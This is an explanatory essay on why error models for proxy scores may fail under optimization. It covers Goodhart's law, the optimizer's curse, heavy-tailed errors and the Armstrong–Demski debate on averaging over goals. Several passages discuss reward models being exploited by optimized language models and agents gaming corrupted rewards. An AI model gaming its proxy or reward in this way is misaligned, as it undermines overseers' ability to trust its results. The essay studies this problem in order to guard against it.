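# Why credible error models for proxies may be unavailable off-distribution

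## The argument and the terms it needs

A proxy is a measurable score that an agent optimizes in place of something harder to measure. Schools, for example, use test scores as a proxy for learning. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, lists other proxies: step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Proxies tend to follow what economists call Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. An agent that knows this can try to estimate its proxy's typical error and correct for it. Whether the correction works depends on where the estimate comes from.

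Suppose a school district must choose a mathematics lesson plan. It scores each plan by pupils' average mark out of 100 on a written test. That average is the proxy. The district wants pupils to understand the mathematics, and we assume that a long oral examination, marked on the same scale, measures understanding correctly. A plan's true value is then its average oral mark. The proxy error is the proxy score minus the true value, so it is positive when the written test overrates a plan.

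Oral examinations are expensive, and the district has held them for only forty plans, all ordinary ones in which pupils spend up to three hours a week practising on old test papers. The data distribution is the distribution of plans like these, for which the district has seen both marks. A plan with eight hours of practice papers a week is off-distribution, meaning it lies where the data distribution puts little or no probability.

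The district can use the forty pairs of marks to build an error model, a probability distribution for the proxy error, which may differ between plans. Suppose the written mark is 2 points higher than the oral mark on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 3. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation is an error model, and a decent one for ordinary plans. Machine-learning researchers also use error models. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) plots the errors of process reward models, which estimate the chance that a half-finished piece of reasoning will end in a correct answer. The estimates mostly exceed the observed success rates, and calibration on further data brings the average error close to zero.

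The last term is selection pressure, which is how strongly a procedure favours options with high proxy scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models it as a minimum score that options must exceed, with a higher minimum meaning more pressure. Another form is best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the top scorer. A district applies far more pressure when it chooses the top scorer from a hundred thousand software-generated plans than when it chooses from ten.

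### Four steps

The case against relying on the district's error model runs as follows.

1. The district fits its error model on plans whose true value it has observed.
2. Optimization moves its choices away from plans like those.
3. Among the plans it reaches, optimization favours the ones that the proxy overrates.
4. So the error model's accuracy on the data does not show that it is accurate on the plans the district ends up choosing.

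The argument shows only that the error model's record on the forty ordinary plans is no evidence that it is right about the chosen ones. It could still be right about them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give nearly the same argument for language models. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score well on it, which changes the answers the language model produces. Good prediction on the old answers does not guarantee good prediction on the new ones, so Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough. For example, a reward model may learn that people tend to prefer longer answers, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, and optimization then produces needlessly long ones.

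The data can't settle what happens further out. Suppose that, ignoring scatter, the written mark is 60 plus 4 points for every weekly hour of practice papers, and that there are two hypotheses about the oral mark. Under the first, the oral mark is 58 plus 4 points an hour, however many hours there are. Under the second, it follows the same line up to three hours and then drops by 6 points for each further hour, because practice starts to take time away from teaching.

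| Weekly hours of practice | Written mark | Oral mark, first hypothesis | Oral mark, second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 72 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 92 | 90 | 40 |

The two hypotheses give every observation from the forty plans the same probability, so no goodness-of-fit test or held-out sample can tell them apart, and four thousand more ordinary plans would not help. A Bayesian who starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after seeing the data. Under either hypothesis, a district that maximizes the written mark picks eight hours if that is the most its timetable allows. The proxy error there is 2 points under one hypothesis and 52 under the other. An error model that predicts 2 gets that number from its assumed functional form.

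Statisticians know the general version of this problem. King and Zeng (2006) prove in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that the farther an inference is from the data, the more it depends on the choice of model. They warn that conclusions from a well-fitting model can rest on speculation hidden in convenient assumptions.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, construct a harsher pair of worlds. Their agent can visit every state, but it sees only a reward signal that may be false. They pair any true reward function between 0 and 1 with one minus that function, and adjust the corruption so that the agent sees the same signal in both worlds. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so a policy that does well in one does equally badly in the other. Even after seeing the proxy in every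 state, the agent cannot learn the true reward, because nothing restricts what the errors may be.

Selection can also favour cases that are rare in the data even when every candidate comes from the same source. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-N through a curve that gives the average true value at each rank of the proxy score. With N at 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, but a random sample of a hundred labelled candidates contains only about one such case. The paper also bounds the effect of a hidden defect. If two curves agree everywhere except in a top fraction δ of the ranks, the average true values of their winners differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of possible values. For a defect confined to the top thousandth of ranks, this bound rises from about 1% of the range when N is 10 to 63% when N is 1,000.

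Some bad proxies fail differently. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact example with five possible outputs. Under one proxy, selection first raises the true reward to about 0.68, then concentrates on a single output and lowers the true reward towards 0.10. A second proxy has its largest error on an output that was already common, and selection under it lowers the true reward from the start. A modest sample of ordinary outputs would expose this second kind of error. The four steps matter for errors that such a sample would miss.

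*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a model in which a judge can be accurate on average and still be badly misleading under optimization. A language model gives a good output, worth 0, most of the time and occasionally one of K bad outputs, each worth −1. An automated judge scores the good output correctly but gives every bad one a positive score. If that score is 1 and bad outputs make up 1% of the total, the judge's average error before optimization is only 0.02. Optimization multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × score) and rescales, where β is the selection pressure. At β = 10, more than 99% of the outputs are bad.

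### Three ways the error model can fail

The simplest problem is that nobody knows the spread of the errors in the new region. The district's standard deviation of 3 might stay at 3 for unfamiliar plans or grow to 30. A wider distribution would cover the larger errors, but nobody can tell from the data how much wider to make it. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, also points out that uncertainty wide enough never to understate the danger might keep an agent from acting at all.

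The shape of the error distribution matters as well as its width. Gui and colleagues analyze the case where the true value is bounded and the error is independent of it. With normally distributed errors, stronger selection keeps improving the choice. With Laplace errors, which have thicker tails, the improvement levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, the candidate selected from a very large pool is on average no better than one picked at random. The data can contain a small heavy-tailed component that doesn't visibly change the curve but still causes this last outcome once N is large enough.

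Selection can also bias the error upward. Suppose a hundred plans are equally good and their written marks scatter with the usual standard deviation of 3. The top scorer will be overrated by about 7.5 points more than a typical plan. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it regressional Goodhart. In an auction, each bid may be an unbiased estimate of what the item is worth, but the winning bid is probably an overestimate. If the district knows how noisy the marks are, it can correct for this by shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward a prior mean.

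Off-distribution the bias can be far larger, because high scores may occur where the test no longer tracks understanding, as in the table's last row. This is called extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes choices into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The fitted relation may be too simple, such as a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms were small in the observed range. Or the relation itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built for and the gauge begins to read too low.

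The errors hardest to model are adversarial, meaning that something is searching for them. Suppose publishers earn a bonus for every point on the written test, so they study its format and write plans that teach pupils to recognize question types. The proxy error then depends on what the publishers discover. If the district announces a correction for hours of practice, they will look for a trick that the correction misses, so past errors are a poor guide to the next one. Manheim and Garrabrant's term "adversarial Goodhart" covers agents whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) extends the worry to searches that involve no outside party, since a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies.

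A strong optimizer can have much the same effect without any opponent. An agent that subtracts the predicted error from the score and maximizes the result is maximizing a new proxy. If the predicted error is too small somewhere, the corrected score is too high there, and a wide search will tend to find that place. Arbital makes this point about Bayesian corrections, which work if the prior and the variance estimates are right and otherwise introduce new flaws for the search to exploit. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether anyone can trust a prior to anticipate the problems with proposals optimized to look good to that prior.

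### What a credible error model needs

An error model is calibrated under selection when its predictions are right on average for the options the optimizer picks. If the district's model predicts that the winning plans are overrated by 9 points, their written marks should exceed their oral marks by 9 points on average. Good calibration on typical plans does not establish calibration on the winning ones.

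The property can sometimes be measured. Gui and colleagues checked the top score ranks on public collections of answers to tasks with checkable solutions and found few failures, all in code generation. So a proxy can remain reliable under the selection pressure that people actually apply. However, the check needs labelled answers at the top ranks, and it can't show whether the proxy remains reliable when selecting from more answers than the collection contains.

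An error model is therefore credible when there is some reason to believe it is calibrated under selection, and that reason has to come from data in the new region or from outside knowledge. The district could collect such data by holding oral examinations for a few eight-hour plans. A result near 40 or near 90 would decide between the two hypotheses.

Which outputs are labeled can matter more than how many. In the model by Dandapanthula and colleagues, suppose there are a hundred bad outputs, again with a total probability of 1% and β at 10, and each label corrects the judge only on the labeled output. By their formulas, there is a 95% probability that after 7,000 labels on ordinary outputs, the optimized model still produces bad outputs at least 96% of the time. With the same probability, about 1,540 labels are enough to make bad outputs almost disappear if they are drawn from a distribution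 that covers what optimization might reach. Both cases would need fewer labels if correcting the judge on one bad output also corrected it on similar ones. Their general method has to assume that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's score, and they write that this assumption "typically cannot be verified".

Outside knowledge can be a physical law that holds beyond the measured range, or a known bound on the error. A bound helps only if it is tight enough to affect the choice. The district knows that no plan can be overrated by more than 100 points, but that bound is too loose to help it choose.

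Everitt and colleagues show that the right knowledge about corruption can let an agent learn the true reward, but that this knowledge has to be specific. In one of their settings, the agent can observe a state's reward from several other states. It can then learn the true reward if one of those states is known to be reliable, or by majority vote if it has observations from more than 2q of them and at most q can be corrupt. But in their basic setting, where the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state, a bound on the number of corrupt states is not enough. Even a Bayesian agent that models the corruption and knows that at most two states are corrupt can do almost as badly as possible, because it cannot find out which ones.

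Such backing may be missing, but it is not always impossible to have. Arbital describes a favourable case, due to Garrabrant, in which the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation. Choosing the highest proxy score is then the best strategy and will probably yield a very high true value. Someone with good grounds for believing in that distribution has a credible error model at any distance from the data. Getting those grounds is difficult because observing true values in the new region may be expensive or dangerous. Neth argues that when value depends on things nobody can measure, or when the damage comes late, it is hard even to tell whether a proxy is failing.

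One reply to the argument is that the agent should increase its uncertainty in unfamiliar regions, so that a high score there counts for less. Shrinkage, averaging over possible goals, ensembles of reward models and penalties on novel answers test this reply. The other reply is that the agent can learn the errors in those regions, by gathering true values or by modelling how the proxy goes wrong. Protein design tests this second reply, because a laboratory can measure what an algorithm proposes. Quantilizers, which pick at random among the better-scoring ordinary actions, rely on a bound on average error instead of an error model for each option.

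## Shrinkage in a pool that hides a few badly measured options

The winner's curse also affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value and expects to receive that much. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this version the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so a person who picks it expects 0.85 on average but receives zero. With thirty such options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

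The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that paper's figures after finding an error in their simulation. If the true values of three options are one unit apart, a person who picks the option with the highest estimate finds the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of their pick by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported.

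A single candidate can produce the same effect if it is accepted only when its measurement exceeds a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies AI systems that try out changes to themselves and keep the ones that measure well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The measurement is unbiased, but when it shows an improvement, it overstates the change's effect by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

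In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse affects the forecast and that the decisions need not be bad. That is right as long as all the estimates are equally noisy, because the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. When some estimates are much noisier than others, picking that option can be the wrong choice.

### The correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy, in a passage that Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) quotes, is to write down a prior for the true values and an error model for the estimates, apply Bayes' rule, and rank the options by their posterior means. In the simplest case, the true value T has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score V equals T plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance s². Once the optimizer has seen V, the probability density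 of T is proportional to

exp(−T²/2) × exp(−(V − T)²/(2s²)).

The terms in the exponent that contain T sum to −½(1 + 1/s²)T² + (V/s²)T. This is a quadratic in T, so the posterior is again normal, and its mean is at the peak, where (1 + 1/s²)T = V/s². Solving for T gives a posterior mean of V/(1 + s²), which is half the score when the error variance is 1 and a tenth of the score when it is 9.

Ranking options by posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. Given a set of scores, each option's posterior mean is its average true value over all the cases that produce those scores. The optimizer's choice depends only on the scores, so it picks the same option in all of those cases, and that option's average true value equals its posterior mean. This equality holds for every set of scores, so it also holds on average across them. The argument works for any number of options, so a correct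 model is calibrated under selection however strong the selection is. But both the prior and the error model must match the real frequencies.

### Ten thousand options

This calculation shows what happens when the error model is right on average but wrong about a few options. There are 10,000 options, with true values drawn from the normal distribution above. The error variance is 1 for 9,900 of them and 9 for the other 100, perhaps because only a ninth as many pupils sat the test for those 100. All errors are normal with mean zero.

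An ordinary score has a variance of 2, half from the true value and half from the error, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 9,900 standard normal draws averages about 3.85, so the highest ordinary score is about 5.4, with a posterior mean of 2.7. The scores of the 100 badly measured options have a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The largest of 100 draws averages about 2.5, so their highest score is about 7.9, but its posterior mean is only 0.8. One of these badly measured options ranks first in the whole pool about 98% of the time.

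Suppose the optimizer tries to learn the error variance by measuring the true values of 200 options picked at random. On average, the sample will contain about two of the badly measured options, and 13% of the time it will contain none. Even two are easy to overlook. Nearly half the time, neither has an error of more than 3 points in either direction, and there is a 41% chance that at least one of the ordinary options has an error that large.

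If the sample is perfectly representative, the optimizer finds a pooled error variance of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08 and divides every score by 2.08. No other single divisor predicts true values better over the whole pool, and more random checks would lead to the same one. But it predicts a true value of 3.8 for the top scorer, which is worth 0.8 on average. Dividing every score by the same number also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the optimizer still picks the wrong option.

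An optimizer that can identify the 100 badly measured options avoids both mistakes. It divides their scores by ten and the rest by two, then picks the best ordinary option. It predicts a value of 2.7 and gets 2.7 on average. It uses the same prior and rule as before, and only its error model has changed.

Even part of that knowledge is useful. Suppose the optimizer knows that 1% of the options have an error variance of 9 but not which ones. The odds are about 1,300 to 1 that an option scoring 7.9 is one of them, so the optimizer correctly computes a posterior mean of 0.8. The posterior mean rises with the score to 1.9 at about 4.4, then falls to 0.7 at 7. The best choice is therefore an option scoring near 4.4, although about seventeen others score higher.

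| What the optimizer knows about the errors | Score of its choice | Value it expects | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pooled variance of 1.08 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| That 1% have variance 9, but not which | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Which options have variance 9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Real rankings can have a similar dip at the top. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached no better than about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects. The paper also describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which firms' results come from normal distributions with different means and variances. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be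 the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean.

How many candidates this takes depends heavily on the difference in spread. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares a language model's correct and wrong answers, with normally distributed scores in each group. The correct answers have the higher mean and the wrong ones the larger standard deviation. Drawing more candidates helps at first, until the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

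n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the means differ by 2 points, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates when the standard deviations differ by 1 point and at about 3,000 when they differ by half a point. A small error in estimating the spread of the wrong answers can therefore change the safe number of candidates by a factor of hundreds.

In the 10,000-option pool, checking the twenty highest-scoring options would reveal far more of the problem than checking two hundred at random. The top twenty include about nine badly measured options, whose errors average about 5 points.

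### Bias in the small group

Suppose the proxy also overrates the 100 badly measured options by 3 points on average. Their best score rises to about 10.9, but the option with that score is still worth 0.8. The pooled figures barely change, with an average error of 0.03 over all options and an error variance of 1.17 instead of 1.08. The pooled correction now predicts 5.0 for the winner. An optimizer that accounts for which options are noisy but not for the bias does much better. It divides 10.9 by ten, predicts 1.1, and still picks the ordinary option worth 2.7.

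This protection disappears if the bias comes without extra noise. Suppose the 100 options have a mean error of 3 but the same error variance as all the others, 1. Their best score is about 6.5, and one of them tops the ranking about 94% of the time. An optimizer given every exact error variance will halve that score and estimate the option's value at 3.3, but the option is worth only 1.8. A better estimate requires the mean error of the 100 options, which is set to zero in the formula V/(1 + s²).

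Measuring an option again can expose noise, because the second error will differ from the first, but it won't expose a bias that is the same both times. If a lesson plan's eight hours of practice papers a week crowd out teaching, a second written test will overrate the plan as much as the first did.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that the effect of repeated selection depends on whether errors last. They simulate fifty firms, each with high or low skill, whose performance is skill plus luck. In every period the worst-performing tenth leave and new firms replace them. When each firm keeps the luck it started with and luck has a very heavy-tailed distribution, the share of highly skilled firms among the survivors rises and then falls back to about half, where it began. When luck is normally distributed, the share keeps rising. It also keeps rising under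 the heavy-tailed distribution if every firm draws new luck each period, because surviving many rounds then takes more than one extreme draw.

### The error's tail and its link to true value

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When true values are bounded and errors are independent, its results match those of Gui and colleagues. Exponential errors lead to the weak form, and power-law errors lead to the strong form, where the average true value rises and then falls back.

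The proxy's overall correlation with true value is a poor guide to whether this will happen. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 can become counterproductive once selection is stricter than the top 49%, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In simulations of best-of-N with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that a higher correlation delayed and softened the downturn but didn't prevent it. Errors from Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom or fewer always produced a downturn. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution is close to normal, adding candidates kept helping.

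A heavy tail in the error matters less if the true values have a heavier one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the true value has the thicker tail, the proxy is excellent, because an extreme score most likely belongs to an extremely good option. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) includes a related theorem for thin-tailed errors. If the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it, with a tail that falls off faster than any exponential, the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

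These theorems describe the limit of very strong selection, which may be far from any actual pool. The thin-tail theorem applies to the 10,000-option example because all its errors are normal, and the posterior mean does start to rise again beyond a score of 7, by a tenth of a point for every point of score. But an optimizer that always takes the top scorer would need about fifty billion options to get back to the posterior mean of 1.9 it could have had at a score of 4.4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical work with log-normal errors, though they warn that the computations may not be reliable.

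The results change again when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but the error's tail is thickest for the worst options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected options goes to minus infinity. This outcome can't be predicted from the error's mean and variance alone, even if both are known at every level of true value. In other simulations by Gui and colleagues, the error variance depended on the true value. Best-of-N then did worse than picking at random in the worst case, and one failing proxy had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

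Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more generally. In their first case, the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, so options scoring above a high threshold m have an average true value of about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that the true value varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive, so stricter selection keeps helping. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, it is −0.25, and each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. This proxy overrates bad options and underrates good ones so much that it tends to rank worse options higher, even though neither the true value nor the error is heavy-tailed.

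In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the true value is lower. Selection then drives the true value down to its minimum. Within this family of errors, the true value falls faster when the tail is thinner, the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. So knowing the error's overall distribution exactly isn't enough to tell whether selecting harder will help.

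### Whether a rough prior is better than none

Chris Smith, who had worked on cost-effectiveness models at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the best-known objection to the Bayesian remedy on Coverage Critic. He accepts that Bayesian methods are technically correct and that the remedy may be excellent for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of how the same projects turned out. But most philanthropic decisions have no such record, and he thinks people who recommend the remedy anyway are making what the writer David Chapman calls a wrong-way reduction, which means replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something nobody has. A gut feeling about an unfamiliar technology might suggest a probability of 1 in 10,000 or, on second thought, 1 in 100, and Smith doubts that writing down either number turns ignorance into a prior.

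Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, had called the same remedy straightforward. A commenter on the Forum's copy of *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) also defended it. He argued that people can always specify a prior, and that any particular prior is hard to defend but just as hard to attack. He asked how anyone could adjust for the curse without using probabilities at least implicitly. Smith had suggested favouring projects that look good under several models, but the commenter pointed out that selecting on the number of favourable models creates another optimizer's curse.

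The 10,000-option pool gives this reply some support. Suppose the optimizer believes that 0.1% of the options have an error variance of 9, when the real share is 1%. It will pick an option with a score near 5.3, expect 2.4 and get about 1.5. That is less than it expected, but nearly twice what it gets with the pooled correction. Unfounded suspicion also worsens the result. If every option were ordinary but the optimizer believed that 1% were noisy, it would pick an option with a score near 4.4 and get 2.2 instead of 2.7.

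A wrong prior over true values does less damage if the optimizer knows which options are noisy. With a prior variance of 2 instead of 1, it expects 3.6 from the best ordinary option instead of 2.7, but it still picks that option. It also doesn't need the exact error variance of the noisy options, since guessing 4 instead of 9 would nearly always lead to the same choice.

Some statistical methods rely even less on the prior. In *Compound Selection Decisions*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026) consider problems such as choosing neighbourhoods with high economic mobility from noisy estimates. They note that ranking by shrunken estimates is optimal if the model of the true values is right, but that such models are often wrong, and a wrong one can make the selection worse. Their method assumes no distribution for the true values. It estimates how well each selection rule in a given class would perform,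 then picks the best. It does assume that each estimate is unbiased and has a normal error with known variance. Sampling theory supplies that variance for survey averages, but there is no comparable source for a proxy that may fail in ways nobody has catalogued.

Smith's critic argued that the curse changes the ranking only when someone compares well-understood projects with poorly understood ones. Smith answered that each poorly understood project has its own footing, and "we're somewhat ignorant about how firm that footing is". The optimizer in the example has the same problem when it knows only the pooled variance. A rough prior helps only to the extent that it allows for some scores being much less reliable than others. Similarly, priors over whole goals have to include the right possibilities. GiveWell adjusts its estimates, but acknowledges in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in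 Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its approach to the optimizer's curse is correct. To find out, it would have to compare its best guesses with true values that it typically doesn't observe.

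## Averaging over possible goals: Armstrong against Demski

A prior over goals can improve a decision even when no data can distinguish between the goals. Suppose the school district gives equal weight to its two hypotheses about the oral mark. An eight-hour plan would lead to an oral mark of 90 under one and 40 under the other, so its expected oral mark is 65. A three-hour plan would lead to 70 under both. A district that maximizes the expected oral mark therefore chooses three hours, while one that maximizes the written mark chooses eight.

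Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, defends the general version of this method. The agent lists candidate utility functions, each of which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. It then weights each function by its probability of being the right one and maximizes the weighted average. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong argues that this can work well against Goodhart's law, provided the designers include all their knowledge and all their uncertainty.

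In the lesson-plan example, the method's decision depends on the prior. Beyond three hours, each further hour adds 4 marks under the first hypothesis and removes 6 under the second. If the second hypothesis has a weight below 40%, the expected mark keeps rising and the district chooses eight hours after all.

### A thousand things people might care about

In Armstrong's example, an agent can raise 1,005 variables that start at zero. It knows that humans care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing x in a variable sets it to √x, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value.

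The naive proxy is the mean of the five known variables. An agent that maximizes it invests 200 in each, raising each to about 14, and leaves all the other variables at zero.

Armstrong's first improvement is to make the objective the mean of all 105 variables that humans care about. The agent can't compute this mean, but it can compute its expected value, which weights each unknown variable a tenth as much as a known one. With square-root returns, the best investment in a variable is proportional to the square of its weight. An ordinary unknown variable therefore gets a hundredth of the money a known one gets and reaches a tenth of the known one's level, while the stiff variables stay close to zero.

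Armstrong still finds this unsatisfactory because human value is fragile, and losing one important thing can spoil an otherwise good outcome. His second improvement encodes this by making the objective the minimum of the 105 variables. The table shows the calculations for the three policies with 40 stiff variables.

| Objective | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown | Each stiff unknown | Expected mean of the 105 | Expected minimum of the 105 |
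|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five known | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.03 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With 40 stiff variables, there is a 99% chance that humans care about at least one of them, so the last agent protects them all. In Armstrong's plots, that agent neglects the stiff variables when there are only a few and treats all variables equally once there are about 40 stiff ones. The plots fit a stiff-variable cost 1,600 times the ordinary one, but Armstrong states a cost of 40 times. At that cost, the agent would protect even a single stiff variable, since ignoring it gives an expected minimum of 0.90 and protecting it gives 0.98.

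The result in the second row depends heavily on diminishing returns. If investing x set a variable to x, each unit spent on a known variable would add 1, and each unit spent on an unknown one would add an expected 0.1. The agent would then put its whole budget into the five known variables, as the naive agent does. The result in the third row doesn't depend on diminishing returns, because a minimum can't rise while any variable that counts stays at the lowest value.

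The table also shows that the agent needs the right form of objective. If the true value is the mean, the agent that protects everything does slightly worse than the naive one (0.62 against 0.67). If the true value is the minimum, the agent that maximizes the expected mean gets almost nothing, even though it has the correct list of variables and the correct probabilities. Armstrong adds that his agent starts with a list of the thousand candidates, all things people might want more of. Compiling such a list and handling a variable that people might want either high or low are further problems.

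### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He begins with what he calls a loose intuition that if a nearly right function is unsafe to optimize hard, a weighted average of such functions should be unsafe too, because it is also only nearly right. He grants that the average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization, but he sees that as a difference of degree. Armstrong's table suggests that the difference can be large if the list is right.

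Demski's second objection is that the list of hypotheses may not include a true one. Bayesian methods usually need to assume that it does, an assumption called realizability, to guarantee good results. Demski thinks this is unrealistic because an agent is a small part of a world much more complicated than any probability distribution it can use. Suppose the written test has no geometry questions and a publisher writes a plan that skips geometry. Both of the district's hypotheses predict the oral mark from hours of practice alone, so no weighting of the two would lower the plan's score. Without realizability, beliefs may also fail to settle as evidence comes in. And Demski doubts that people have a true utility function for the list to include.

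The third objection is about calibration. Demski had earlier written that Bayes' rule defeats regressional Goodhart, or the winner's curse, but he now withdraws this because the proof needs a correct prior. A Bayesian with a wrong prior can repeatedly overestimate without correcting for it, as a calibrated learner would. For example, if options with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner marks them down, and the top choices are then options with estimates just below 0.99. But it can learn this only from cases it has seen. It becomes calibrated eventually, but Demski points out that this does not cover extreme values it has rarely met.

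Finally, even a true hypothesis on the list may have no effect. Suppose the district has three candidate accounts of understanding, each scored from 0 to 1. The true one, the ability to explain, has the largest weight.

| Plan | Speed (weight 30%) | Recall of methods (30%) | Ability to explain (40%, true) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced teaching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Pure drill | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

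The district picks pure drill, which is worthless by the true standard. Demski's rough analysis is that the true function is guaranteed some consideration only if its weight is above one half. Let w be that weight, and let every function run from 0 to 1. The best option by the true function has a weighted average of at least w, and the worst has at most 1 − w, so the agent may prefer the worst option if w is below one half but not if it is above. Even above one half, the guarantee is weak, because the chosen option's true score need only reach (2w − 1)/w, or 0.33 when w is 0.6. If a rival function has a wider scale than 0 to 1, a weight above one half isn't enough.

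Demski says this is a worst case. Candidates have high weights because they fit what people have said and done, so they should agree about a great deal. But in the comments he explains why a strong search may still find the bad cases. The candidates agree on plans like those people have already judged. They vary more on unfamiliar plans, and there are many more of those. Some will score very high under most of the candidates and terribly under one, whose score is then outweighed.

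### Armstrong's replies

In the comments on Demski's essay, Armstrong agrees that the method needs realizability, meaning that the truth must be among the hypotheses, and proposes a way to guarantee it. His research defines the right set of preferences as the output of a procedure that starts from observations of people and applies stated assumptions about how these bear on their values. A big enough list of hypotheses then includes that output by definition. However, the procedure's assumptions may be wrong, and a larger list leaves less weight for each candidate. Demski said he would still prefer methods that don't need a true hypothesis, partly because people don't exactly have utility functions.

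Armstrong also suggests that the list need not include every future problem, as long as we define something that will recognize new problems when they come up.

He replies that the argument about one half holds only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If value is fragile, the true function falls steeply when something essential is missing, and the designers can write that in. Suppose that pupils in the table above who can't explain anything count as −1 instead of 0. Pure drill then averages 0.2 and the district chooses balanced teaching, although the true function's weight is still 40%.

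So a steep loss can make up for a low weight, but the loss has to grow as the weight shrinks. If the ability to explain had a weight of 1%, with the rest divided equally between the other two, it would take a score of about −49 to stop the district from choosing pure drill. A mistaken hypothesis with a weight of 1% and a predicted loss of 100 can block a good plan in the same way, so the designers have to know both that there are losses and roughly how steep they are.

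Another exchange in the comments shows why linearity matters. Demski imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. Suppose one unit of metal makes one paperclip or one staple, and an object that works as both takes 2.2 units. With 100 units, the agent expects a value of 50 from making only paperclips and about 45 from making the dual-purpose objects, so it puts all the metal into one goal. If the object took less than 2 units, the agent would make it and serve both goals. Diminishing returns would also change the agent's behaviour. If n objects were worth √n, splitting the metal equally would give an expected value of 7.1, against 5 for making only paperclips.

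One of the commenters thinks the agent should avoid these gambles by consulting a human whenever a plan scores very badly under even one plausible function. Demski accepts that this works for a while. But asking takes time and effort, and eventually no available evidence may distinguish the remaining hypotheses, as with the district's two hypotheses if oral examinations of eight-hour plans were impossible. The agent would then optimize fully for the average of the remaining hypotheses.

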